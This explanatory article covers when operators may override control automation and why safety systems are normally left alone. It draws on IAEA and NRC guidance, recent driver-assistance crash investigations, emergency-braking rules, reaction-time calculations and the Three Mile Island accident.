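# When operators may override automation, and why they should not override safety systems

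## Control systems, safety systems and the operator

In most power stations and chemical plants, and in modern aircraft, trains and cars, automatic equipment does the minute-by-minute work and an operator supervises it. The operator may be a reactor operator, a pilot, a driver or a traffic controller. Operators sometimes think the equipment is doing the wrong thing, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose action prevails. Designers and regulators broadly agree that the operator should have the final say over ordinary automation, and be able to stop it, reverse it or put another action in its place. They also broadly agree that once a safety system has acted, which it does only after some reading has passed a limit, the operator should normally leave it alone.

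The difference between the two sorts of automation is easiest to see in a small plant, and an invented one will do.

### A vessel, a controller and a trip

A factory heats a liquid in a closed steel vessel. The heat comes from an electric heater, and the hotter the liquid gets, the higher the pressure. The process runs best at 10 bar, roughly ten times the pressure of the atmosphere, and the maker guarantees the steel up to 16 bar. (A real vessel would also have a spring-loaded relief valve. Leaving it out keeps the example simple.)

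Two automatic devices act on the heater. One is a controller. Every second it reads a pressure sensor, compares the reading with 10 bar, and turns the heater up a little if the pressure is low or down a little if it is high. When nothing goes wrong, the pressure stays between 9.5 and 10.5 bar. The controller is a control system, which is automation that keeps a process within its normal range.

The other device is a high-pressure trip. It has its own sensor and its own switch in the cable that feeds the heater. When the sensor reads 13 bar, the switch opens and cuts power to the heater. The trip makes no small corrections and may do nothing for months. It is a safety system, meaning separate automation that acts only when a reading passes a limit, to prevent or reduce harm. In nuclear plants, the part of a safety system that detects the danger and starts the response is called the protection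 system. A trip can also act when nothing is wrong, for example if its sensor has drifted and reads 13 bar when the true pressure is 10 bar. Engineers call this a false activation.

The trip is needed when the controller fails. Suppose the controller's sensor sticks at 9 bar. The controller keeps adding heat because the reading does not rise, while the true pressure climbs past 12 bar. At 13 bar the trip cuts the power. It can do so only because its sensor and switch are separate from the controller's.

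The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many states adopt into their own regulations, has turned this arrangement into design requirements for nuclear plants. Requirement 60 of its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016 revision) calls for control systems that hold a plant's process variables within their specified ranges. Requirement 61 calls for a protection system that detects unsafe conditions and starts safety actions automatically. Under paragraph 6.32, the protection system must be able to override unsafe actions of the control system, as the trip does when it cuts off a heater that the controller has turned up. The protection system must also fail safe, which the vessel's designer can achieve with a switch that stays closed only while the trip circuit feeds it current, so that a broken wire turns the heat off. Requirement 64 covers separation between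 the two systems, but they may use the same signal if the designers decouple them adequately and classify the shared signal equipment as part of the protection system.

### What the operator can do to each

When discussing override, it is more useful to define "operator" narrowly, as the person who supervises the process and can act on it immediately. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) uses the word more broadly, for everyone involved in running, maintaining, testing or overseeing a plant.

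The vessel's operator might want to overrule the controller for a reason the controller cannot detect. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes a tank with a leak. As long as the automation can pump in enough water to keep the level right, the operators may not know about the leak. Similarly, a gasket on the vessel could leak steam while the controller makes up the loss with extra heat and the display stays at 10 bar. An alert operator notices that the heater is running at 70 per cent of its power instead of the usual 40, switches the controller to manual and reduces the heat by hand. This is an override, and the passage of control from the automation to the operator is a takeover. A milder option is to redirect the controller by giving it a target of 8 bar and leaving it in charge of the heater.

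The operator can also start the trip by pressing a red button on the panel, which opens the trip's switch. If the pressure is 12 bar and rising by a bar a minute, the operator may press the button without waiting for 13. This is called manual initiation, which means starting a safety action by hand, whether or not the automation has called for it. The operator can also use the button if the pressure passes 13 bar and the trip has failed to act.

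Forcing the switch closed again is also an override, and it is the kind that the rule against overriding safety systems is meant to prevent. Suppose the trip has cut the heat with a batch half finished, and the operator restores power to the heater because they suspect the trip's sensor is faulty.

A reset can look like an override, because the heater can run again after either one. After the trip has acted, the vessel cools and the pressure drops below 13 bar within minutes. If the switch then closed by itself, the faulty controller would drive the pressure back up, and it would keep rising and falling around the limit until someone noticed. Designers therefore often latch a safety action, so that it runs to completion unless someone deliberately resets it. On a well-designed panel, the reset button has no effect while the pressure is above the limit. Once the pressure has fallen, pressing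 it only readies the trip to act again, and the operator has to turn the heater back on separately. Nuclear operators use stopping conditions, a written set of plant readings that must all be satisfactory before anyone may end a safety action.

Finally, a bypass is a deliberate arrangement that keeps a safety system from acting for a time, usually for testing, repair or start-up. Unlike an override, which responds to something already happening, a bypass is planned and normally begins while the process is calm. For example, a technician checks the vessel's trip once a month by feeding its circuit a false reading of 13 bar. Each test would otherwise cut the heat and spoil a batch, so the technician first turns a key that holds the heater's switch closed whatever the trip circuit does, then runs the test and turns the key back. The vessel has no working trip during the test, and the next operator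 to walk in needs to know that. In paragraph 6.36 the IAEA therefore requires a clear indication of any protection-system bypass during testing or maintenance, for which a lit lamp on the vessel's panel would be enough.

Some bypasses are part of the design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020 edition), which the commission's staff use to judge control rooms, describes one in a boiling-water reactor. When the reactor's mode switch is set to start-up and the pressure is below 1,055 pounds per square inch (about 73 bar), the plant bypasses the signal that would shut the reactor down if the main steam lines closed. The signal is back in service in run mode.

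### Five levels of automation

The vessel's controller and its trip both act without anyone's permission, but much automation falls between fully automatic and manual control. To classify automation in nuclear plants, O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC adapted a scale that Charles Billings had devised for aircraft. The adapted scale has five levels.

| Level | Division of work, after O'Hara and colleagues | In the pressure vessel |
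|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Operators perform every task. | The operator watches the gauge and turns the heater knob. |
| 2. Shared operation | Automation performs some parts of a task and operators the rest. | The controller adjusts the heater; the operator works the filling and draining valves. |
| 3. Operation by consent | Automation acts when operators direct it to. They monitor closely, approve its actions and may intervene. | The controller warms the vessel in stages and waits after each one until the operator presses "continue". |
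| 4. Operation by exception | Automation performs all tasks unless specific circumstances arise. Operators then approve critical decisions and may intervene. | The controller completes the whole warm-up and pauses only if, say, the pressure rises too fast. |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Automation performs all tasks. Operators monitor it and back it up if necessary, feasible and permitted. | The trip cuts the heat at 13 bar; the operator presses the red button if it does not. |

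The level of automation depends on how people are using a system at the time, so it can change. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of computerised procedures, software that carries out the steps of a written plant procedure. Operators may normally let the software run a sequence and stop for their consent, but sometimes prefer to control each step themselves, which lowers the level from 3 to 2.

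To choose a level of automation, designers can use the NRC's criteria, which allow them to automate a function when the response must be very fast, the same action recurs often, or the control must be very precise. People should perform functions that depend on knowledge and judgement. They should also perform some that a machine could manage, where they need to stay involved to keep track of the plant or avoid boredom. The trip qualifies for automation because it must respond very fast, and the controller because it repeats the same action. The operator should decide whether to scrap a half-finished batch, because that decision depends on judgement.

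The everyday controller is harder to place on the scale. It holds 10 bar all day without anyone's approval, so it would fit the short description of level 5 in the 2010 paper well enough. Under the stricter table that the NRC printed in 2020, however, a level 5 system "cannot normally be disabled but may be started manually". That definition fits the trip and its red button but not the controller, which the operator can switch off at any moment and which therefore sits nearer to level 4. Most of the scale measures how much of the work the machine does, and only the top also specifies who may stop the machine.

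Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, compare the scale with its rivals and report that it is still the NRC's reference for describing automated functions. It fails three of the seven requirements in their comparison, including that it rate each stage of a task separately. A system may be highly automated in one stage and manual in the next. When an alarm sounds at 12 bar, for example, the detection is wholly automatic and the response wholly manual. On the six-level scale for cars, the duty to cope when things go wrong passes from the driver to the system at one step. Choi and Kim call such a step a tipping point.

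### The two principles in their official form

O'Hara and colleagues' first principle, "locus of authority", is that, in general, "personnel should be in charge of the automation" and should be able to redirect it, stop it and assume control if necessary. They drew this and their other principles from a review of research, existing standards and operating experience, as a basis for the NRC's safety reviews. Many of the studies, they note, had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop displays rather than trained crews working in a reactor control room, so the principle relies on professional judgement as well as experiments.

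The words "in general" leave room for exceptions, and O'Hara and colleagues give one. Automation may start an action that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, or one that they should have performed and did not. Their example is the scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor. They do not settle whether an operator may stop a scram once it has begun. Ten years later the NRC was more explicit, advising that users should be able to redirect automation, stop it and take over from it "except where automation is mandatory or operates outside the users' capabilities". Its examples of this exception are scram and emergency core cooling, which delivers water to the reactor when the normal supply fails. In these cases the operator's primary role is to back up the automation. This is guidance, so NRC reviewers may accept a design that departs from it.

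The IAEA's version, paragraph 6.33, is a requirement on designers. The design "shall prevent operator actions that could compromise the effectiveness of the protection system", both in normal running and in accidents, but it "shall not counteract correct operator actions in accident conditions". Designers must also automate safety actions so that nobody has to intervene within a "justified period of time" from the start of the trouble, and give operators the information they need to follow what the automation is doing. The paragraph gives no figure for that period. If a heater stuck at full power raises the vessel's pressure from 13 bar to 16 in three minutes, no designer could justify relying on an operator who may be at the far end of the building.

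How much force this has depends on the country. The IAEA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, according to the front matter of its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), the edition that the 2016 text replaced. The standards bind the agency in its own operations and states in the operations that it assists. Other states decide for themselves whether to adopt them. The standards are written mainly for water-cooled reactors on land, and the agency is preparing a full revision to cover other reactor types. The plan for that work, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026), proposes going through the requirements one by one, keeping some and rewording others, so paragraph 6.33 could change. In the spring of 2026 the revision was still at an early stage, and the 2016 wording stood.

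The second principle is a fairly narrow exception to the first. The operator of the vessel may switch off the controller at 10, 12 or 14 bar, and may cut the heat by hand at any pressure. The design must prevent the operator from keeping the heat on when the trip would cut it. It can do that by leaving any such control off the panel, disabling the reset above 13 bar, and keeping the bypass key in a supervisor's safe.

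The second half of paragraph 6.33 is harder to satisfy. Suppose the vessel's designers have the trip close every valve as well as cut the heat. The safety system would then block an operator who correctly tries to open a vent to bring the pressure down. The designers must allow that action and still prevent the operator from turning the heater back on. With one vessel and one heater, they can distinguish the two actions in advance. In a reactor, the same action, such as turning off a cooling pump, can be right in one accident and disastrous in another, and designers cannot tell from the word "correct" which accident the operator will face.

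## When an operator should be able to override automation

The vessel's operator may switch off the controller at any time, but this helps only if the operator then does better than the controller would have. The operator needs a reason to step in, either because they know something the controller's sensor cannot detect or because the controller has failed or left the range its designers planned for. The operator also needs time to act and, preferably, a way to undo the action, because operators are sometimes wrong.

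### Four conditions and a stopped car

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Honda was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet driver approaching from behind saw it and changed lanes abruptly. Between 5 and 15 seconds later, by that driver's estimate, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit the Honda at about 75 mph (33 metres per second), killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, software that steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car in front while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The crash is one of two covered in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

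The Ford's driver could have had information that the software lacked. Street lights lit the road, and the Honda was in plain view for 1,300 feet (about 400 m), probably with some of its rear lights on. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because sensors at long range can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for a false detection endangers the traffic behind.

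*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, by Skores, quotes a Ford spokesperson who told CNN that investigators found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The software was instead operating outside the range it could handle, which is harder for an operator to recognise than a breakdown. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit. Software may also give no sign that it has left its range. According to AP, the US road-safety regulator is investigating Tesla's driving software after crashes in which it failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility, and the case could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

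O'Hara and colleagues want plant displays that let operators work out whether a fault lies in the automation or in the equipment it controls. For the vessel, a second pressure gauge and a reading of heater power would let the operator do this. If the two gauges disagree, the operator should suspect a sensor. If they agree but the heater is working unusually hard, a leak is more likely.

The time available to decide varies. The operator of a vessel with a slowly leaking gasket might have an hour, whereas the driver in San Antonio had about 12 seconds from the moment the Honda came into view. Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. An operator who turns down the heat by hand and then finds that the gasket is sound has lost only a few minutes, but one who drains the half-finished batch into a waste tank cannot get it back. So a designer can reasonably let the operator take manual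 control of the heat with a single switch but require confirmation before draining the batch.

Braking for the Honda would have met all the conditions. The driver could have seen the car, which the software did not respond to, had time to brake, and could have released the brake if he was mistaken. He did not brake, because he was looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station.

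### How designers build an override

The simplest override is a disconnect, such as the switch that puts the vessel's controller into manual or the brake pedal that cancels a car's cruise control. It is quick and hard to misunderstand, but the operator has to take over the whole task at once.

In a force-through design, the operator pushes on the same control that the automation is using until the automation yields. BlueCruise lets a driver make small steering corrections within the lane without switching it off. Drawing on work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, the NTSB explains that requiring less force on the steering wheel makes it easier to share control but lets the car wander more within its lane. Drivers notice the wandering, which discourages them from relying too much on the system, although this benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. Some speed-limiting systems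 have a soft limit, pushing back against the accelerator when the car exceeds the set speed, while others have a hard limit that prevents the car from going faster. Aircraft designers face the same choice.

An override can also leave the automation running but switch it to a mode with different rules. When a driver using hands-free BlueCruise accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel and shows a different icon on the instrument panel. A driver who only wanted to go faster may not notice that they now have to keep their hands on the wheel.

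An operator uses a veto before the automation acts. The vessel's controller, for example, might announce each stage of a warm-up and go ahead unless the operator objects within a minute, rather than waiting for consent. An operator who has left the room has in effect agreed. Vetoes suit slow processes but not, say, a car in an emergency, which has no time to wait for an objection.

Designers outside the nuclear industry have reached similar views on whether the operator or the automation should prevail. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents fourteen design rules, based on a review of 120 articles and revised after two rounds of trials with practitioners. The rules include deferring to people and making technology no more assertive than necessary. Lawmakers have also begun to require override controls for some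 AI systems.

### Deliberate and accidental overrides

Operators can override automation by accident if they bump a control, lean on it or confuse it with the one beside it. Designers usually guard against this with a force threshold, so that a light touch on the wheel has no effect but a firm turn overrides the automation. They can also require the operator to hold a button for a second, lift a cover or confirm the command. These safeguards treat the strength or duration of an action as evidence of intent. They reduce accidental overrides but also slow deliberate ones.

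A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how weak that inference can be. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a driveway and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's software for steering, accelerating and braking under a driver's supervision. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car showed that he overrode the software by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent.

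That is the strongest signal a pedal can give, so the press would have passed any threshold a designer might set. It is less clear whether the driver meant to press it. He told police that he had passed out, and Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) adds that the authorities found no alcohol in his blood and that nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Tesla's head of AI wrote that the accelerator was still down after the impact, which would fit either an unconscious driver or one who had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. However, The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone held searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests that he was at least impatient with the software. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July.

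According to The Next Web's summary, the NTSB blamed the driver instead of the software, but the board has not determined a cause. Its preliminary report also did not make clear whether the software was still steering while the driver held the accelerator down.

The crash also shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop from 30 mph and about 70 m from 70 mph. If the driver had lifted his foot early, he could have corrected the mistake within a few car lengths.

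Software could use other evidence besides the pedal. A car doing twice the speed limit towards the end of a street, with nobody steering, is probably not under deliberate control. Rule-makers have started to consider this kind of check. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) reports that at a UN meeting in September 2025, Germany suggested work on how emergency braking should fit with acceleration control for pedal error, which is meant to catch drivers who press the wrong pedal. Such checks could also stop a driver who has a good reason to floor the accelerator, for example to get off a level crossing.

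### Why drivers may interrupt emergency braking

Full Self-Driving and BlueCruise are control systems, so the principle that the operator should be in charge applies to them. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is close, so it is a safety system by the definition used for the vessel's trip. Rule-makers nevertheless let drivers interrupt it.

According to the introduction to UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and light vans, the driver can take control at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator sharply to the floor (kick-down). This wording is from the 2020 text published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard based on the regulation, repeats the sentence. An older European rule, *Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), required the system to let the driver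 interrupt emergency braking. The system could also let the driver interrupt the warning that came first, and had to do so if the warning used the brakes. The driver could interrupt either one with any "positive action" that showed awareness of the emergency, including operating the direction indicator.

These texts contain most of the argument for the exception. Emergency braking acts for a driver who has not responded. Once the driver deliberately steers or accelerates, the reason for braking has largely gone, and the driver may have a better plan, such as moving into an empty lane. The braking can also be a mistake. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway because of a bridge overhead endangers the traffic behind it, while a vessel merely cools when its heater is off. The driver is also on the spot and can see the road directly.

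The case for letting an operator interrupt automation depends on the action being conscious, and the crash in Katy shows that a floored accelerator does not prove that it was. A mistaken interruption can do serious harm. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking 146 feet (45 m) before a stopped vehicle, it would still hit the vehicle, but at about 39 mph. In the crash data the board cites, that lower speed reduces the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

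In the United States, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the federal rule as it stood in August 2026, sets performance requirements. According to the NTSB's summary of the main requirements, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, and the brakes must at least come on at speeds up to 90.1 mph. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. Most new cars have to comply by September 2029.

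A driver who interrupts automatic emergency braking has judged the emergency at hand, but switching the system off beforehand is a bypass that removes protection in emergencies the driver has not yet seen. Drivers of the Ford Mach-E could switch off emergency braking after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. Emergency braking came back on at the next start. Neither driver in the two Ford crashes had switched it off, but the NTSB called the option a safety risk and recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on in new cars whenever BlueCruise is running.

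The rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention, as well as proposals from Britain and Japan. China has extended the driver's right to intervene to cars with more automation. Under a national standard published in July 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car that drives itself but may ask its user to take over must bring itself to a safe stop if the user fails to respond, and must not prevent the user from intervening while it does so. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

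### How much time a driver needs

A driver can use any of these rights only if there is enough time to react. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph) and a stopped vehicle comes into view 150 m ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 m, to stop. That leaves 86 m, so the driver has about 2.9 seconds to start braking.

| Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Result |
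|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 105 m | Stops with 41 m to spare |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 90 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 75 m | Stops with 11 m to spare |
| 3.5 s | 105 m | 45 m | Hits at about 16 m/s (37 mph) |
| 5.0 s | 150 m | 0 m | Hits at 30 m/s (67 mph) |

The longest reaction time that still avoids the crash is the distance divided by the speed, minus the speed divided by twice the braking rate. Here that is 5 − 2.14, or just under 2.9 seconds. Reacting one second later turns a stop with room to spare into a serious collision.

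Measured reaction times are worryingly close to that limit. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, people drove by hand and glanced at a display inside the car. A hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, only after they had looked back at the road. Drivers who glanced away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who glanced away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and collided more often.

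Both times would be short enough in the worked example, but they are too optimistic for a driver who is supervising automation. The people in the simulator were already driving and watching the road when the hazard began. A driver taking over from BlueCruise may have to look up, realize that the car won't brake, and find the pedal. The times are also averages, so some drivers took longer. Drivers who seldom drive by hand may lose some of the skill they need at that moment.

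People miss hazards more often when they are rare. In a laboratory study that the NTSB describes, people watched short clips of road scenes and missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained one. In other research, drivers saw the hazard but did not act because they expected the automation to respond.

The delay before a car alerts a distracted driver can use up the time left to brake. A camera in the Mach-E tracked the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after 5 seconds of looking away from the road. In the worked example, a driver who looked away just as the stopped vehicle came into view would hear the alert at the moment of impact. The European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP asks for an alert after 3 seconds. By then the car would have 60 m left and need 64 m to stop, so it would still hit the vehicle even if the driver braked instantly,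 but at a much lower speed. Because short glances away add up, Euro NCAP's protocol also counts 10 seconds of looking away within any 30, and the driver has to look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the clock. A brief glance ahead was enough to reset the Mach-E's timer.

The second Ford crash was close to the worked example. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, a Mach-E on hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 72 mph and pushed it into another. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB calculated that the road allowed a clear view of the stopped car from at least 524 feet (160 m), or about 5 seconds away at that speed. With braking at 7 m/s², the Ford's driver would have had about 2.8 seconds to react, compared with about 6.5 seconds at the posted limit of 45 mph. She may have had less time than this, because another car had swerved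 out of the way just ahead of her and may have blocked her view.

By the same calculation, the driver in San Antonio had about 9.5 seconds, which was ample time. The monitoring system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road for about 1 second in total, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. In Philadelphia the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly double the legal limit of 0.08. It found overreliance on the automation in both cases.

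The automation was little help as a backup. In Philadelphia the Ford's sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact. The system's confidence in the detection was too low to trigger emergency braking, and the collision warning began at most 0.2 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at a lower speed of 45 mph.

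### A formula for handing over control

These cases suggest that control should pass to a person when that person would do enough better to justify the trouble of switching. Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois express this idea mathematically in two papers. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats the human and the automation as a team that shares the aim of keeping a task's total penalty low, which includes errors, such as drifting out of a lane, and the effort of control. Exactly one of them is in charge at each step.

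Suppose the automation is in charge. Let G be the gap between the expected cost of the rest of the task if it stays in charge and the expected cost if the human takes over. If G is positive, the human would do better. Taking over costs the human h, which covers the effort of switching attention and the risk in the transition. An attempted override succeeds with probability p. It may fail because of a delay in the interface, for example, and h is lost either way. On average, then, an attempt saves pG and costs h, so it is worth making only when

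G ≥ h ÷ p.

The team can also use an agreed handover, which always succeeds but adds a loss a on the automation's side. The human should override without waiting for agreement when G is at least h ÷ p but no more than a ÷ (1 − p). Above the upper limit, the agreed handover is better. This range exists only if p is at least h ÷ (h + a).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, an override can be the best choice only if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is above 0.6. An operator whose attempts succeed 70 per cent of the time should override when the gap is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If attempts succeed only 40 per cent of the time, an override is never the best choice, and an agreed handover is better than leaving the automation in charge once the gap exceeds h + a, or 0.5. The published rule is less accurate in this case because its proof never compares those two options. It leaves the automation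 in charge until the gap reaches h ÷ p, or 0.75, although at a gap of 0.6 the handover would be better by 0.1.

The figures 0.3 and 0.2 come from the companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), which simulated a small drone descending to a set height over three seconds. The paper's switching rule had a total cost of 40.5, against 43.2 with the human always in charge and 45.6 with the automation always in charge. A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far off target, did worst, at 55.3. It ignored the cost of switching and the chance that the human would not intervene. In the lane-keeping simulation in *Flip-Team*, the worst-case cost was about 19 per cent lower than with automation alone, but only about 1 per cent lower than with the human steering throughout. Most of the gain therefore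 came from using the better driver, which was the human because the simulation was set up that way.

The two papers also define p differently. The drone paper defines it as the human's tendency to intervene, while *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds. The *Flip-Team* definition fits the formula better, since it makes little sense to count the effort of a takeover that the person never tried.

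The assumptions are strong. Both parties have the same objective, the costs are known, and each party controls the machine by a fixed linear rule. The simulated human is also a formula, which steers competently from the first tenth of a second after taking over. Reaction time, which decided the outcome of the worked example, appears only indirectly, in h and p. For a driver absorbed in a navigation screen, p would be close to zero, and h ÷ p could exceed any gap short of a catastrophe. In that situation, the drone paper recommends alerting the person or making it easier to take over, rather than relying on an override.

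Using the model would also require a value for p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it by recording how often an operator intervenes over many repetitions of the same task. That might work for a drone that makes the same descent every day, but a driver may meet a stopped car in a fast lane only once in a lifetime, so there would be almost no interventions to count.

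## Why safety-system actions are normally left alone

An operator who stops a safety system takes away protection that is already working, whereas a driver who brakes for a stopped car adds an action that the automation failed to take. The operator's reasons may seem just as good as the driver's. In the best-known example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators cut back the emergency water supply to a reactor that was losing its cooling water.

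### The accident at Three Mile Island

The accident happened in the station's second reactor. Pumps drove water through the core, which holds the uranium fuel, and then through steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water that boiled and drove the turbine. The reactor's own water was very hot but stayed liquid because the system held it at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. A tank called the pressurizer maintained that pressure with a cushion of steam above a pool of water. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system contained.

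Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 per cent of full power, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The reactor's water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded and its pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch (155 bar). A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened and released steam, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor scrammed. So far the plant had responded as designed. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had, and the water had to carry that heat away.

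The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had come down, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but it did not show the valve's position. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. Steam and water kept escaping for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

After two minutes the pressure had fallen far enough to start high-pressure injection, which is part of the emergency core cooling system. Two pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. The pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, partly because the pumps were adding water. Closed valves had also kept emergency feedwater from reaching the steam generators. The generators boiled dry, so the reactor's water heated up again and expanded.

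Edward Frederick, one of two operators at the controls, concluded that the pumps were injecting too much water and that "we were soon going to have a solid system". A reactor system "goes solid" when water fills all of it, including the pressurizer, leaving no steam cushion. Pressure is then harder to control because water hardly compresses. The operators had also learned that going solid might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps started, Frederick stopped one and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

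A minute or so later the water reached its boiling point at the reduced pressure. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level there was now rising because of the boiling, but the operators still took it to mean that there was plenty of water, and they began draining some off. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. Full injection would have supplied about three times that average, and the reduced flow less than a third of it.

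Several other readings pointed to the leak, but the operators explained them away or did not know what they meant.

| What the operators saw | How they took it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light showed that the power was off | The valve had shut | The valve had stuck open |
| The pressurizer level was high | The system had plenty of water | Steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer |
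| The relief valve's drain pipe was hot, reaching 285°F (141°C) | Heat remained from the valve's brief opening | Steam was still flowing through the pipe |
| Water was collecting in a sump under the reactor building | They did not know where it came from, and stopped the sump pumps | The escaping water had filled its drain tank and overflowed |
| The neutron count in the core was above normal | They did not recognise what it meant | Steam bubbles were forcing water away from the fuel |
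| The main coolant pumps were shaking violently | The pumps or piping might break, so they shut the pumps down | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

At 6:22 a.m. the operators stopped the leak by closing a backup block valve between the pressurizer and the stuck relief valve. They did not restore strong injection for almost another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water. Parts of the core reached 3,500 to 4,000°F (about 1,900 to 2,200°C).

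The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident for the President, estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. It put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor. The accident injured and killed nobody, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association.

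The Commission also concluded that if the operators had not cut the injection, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open. They could also have saved the core by closing the block valve early, but they would have needed to know that the relief valve was open, while leaving the injection on required no diagnosis.

### The same decision at Davis-Besse

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had made the same decision eighteen months earlier. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost feedwater to a steam generator, and its relief valve opened and closed repeatedly until it stuck open. The pressure fell, high-pressure injection started automatically, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the injection back.

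The operators recognised the leak after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve. The pressurizer level later dropped again as the steam in the system collapsed, and they restarted the injection. The event did no serious harm, partly because the reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent of full power and its fuel was nearly new, so there was much less decay heat to remove.

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, investigated the Davis-Besse event for the company. According to his testimony in the President's Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979), he asked the company's simulator instructors whether they taught operators when to stop injection. They told him that operators learned to check that the pressurizer level, pressure and temperature were all under control first. None of them could explain why the Davis-Besse crew had acted differently.

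Kelly was still unsure about the company's written guidance, and on 1 November 1977 he sent a memo to seven colleagues. He proposed that operators continue the injection unless the temperature was steady or falling, the pressurizer level was rising, and the pressure was at least 1,600 pounds per square inch (110 bar) and rising. None of the seven gave him their thoughts.

Frank Walters, of the department that dealt with customers, replied instead. He wrote that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training and the reasons behind it. He and the training staff assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant, which is roughly what happens when water leaks from a pipe. But when steam escapes from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure can fall while the level rises, as happened at Davis-Besse.

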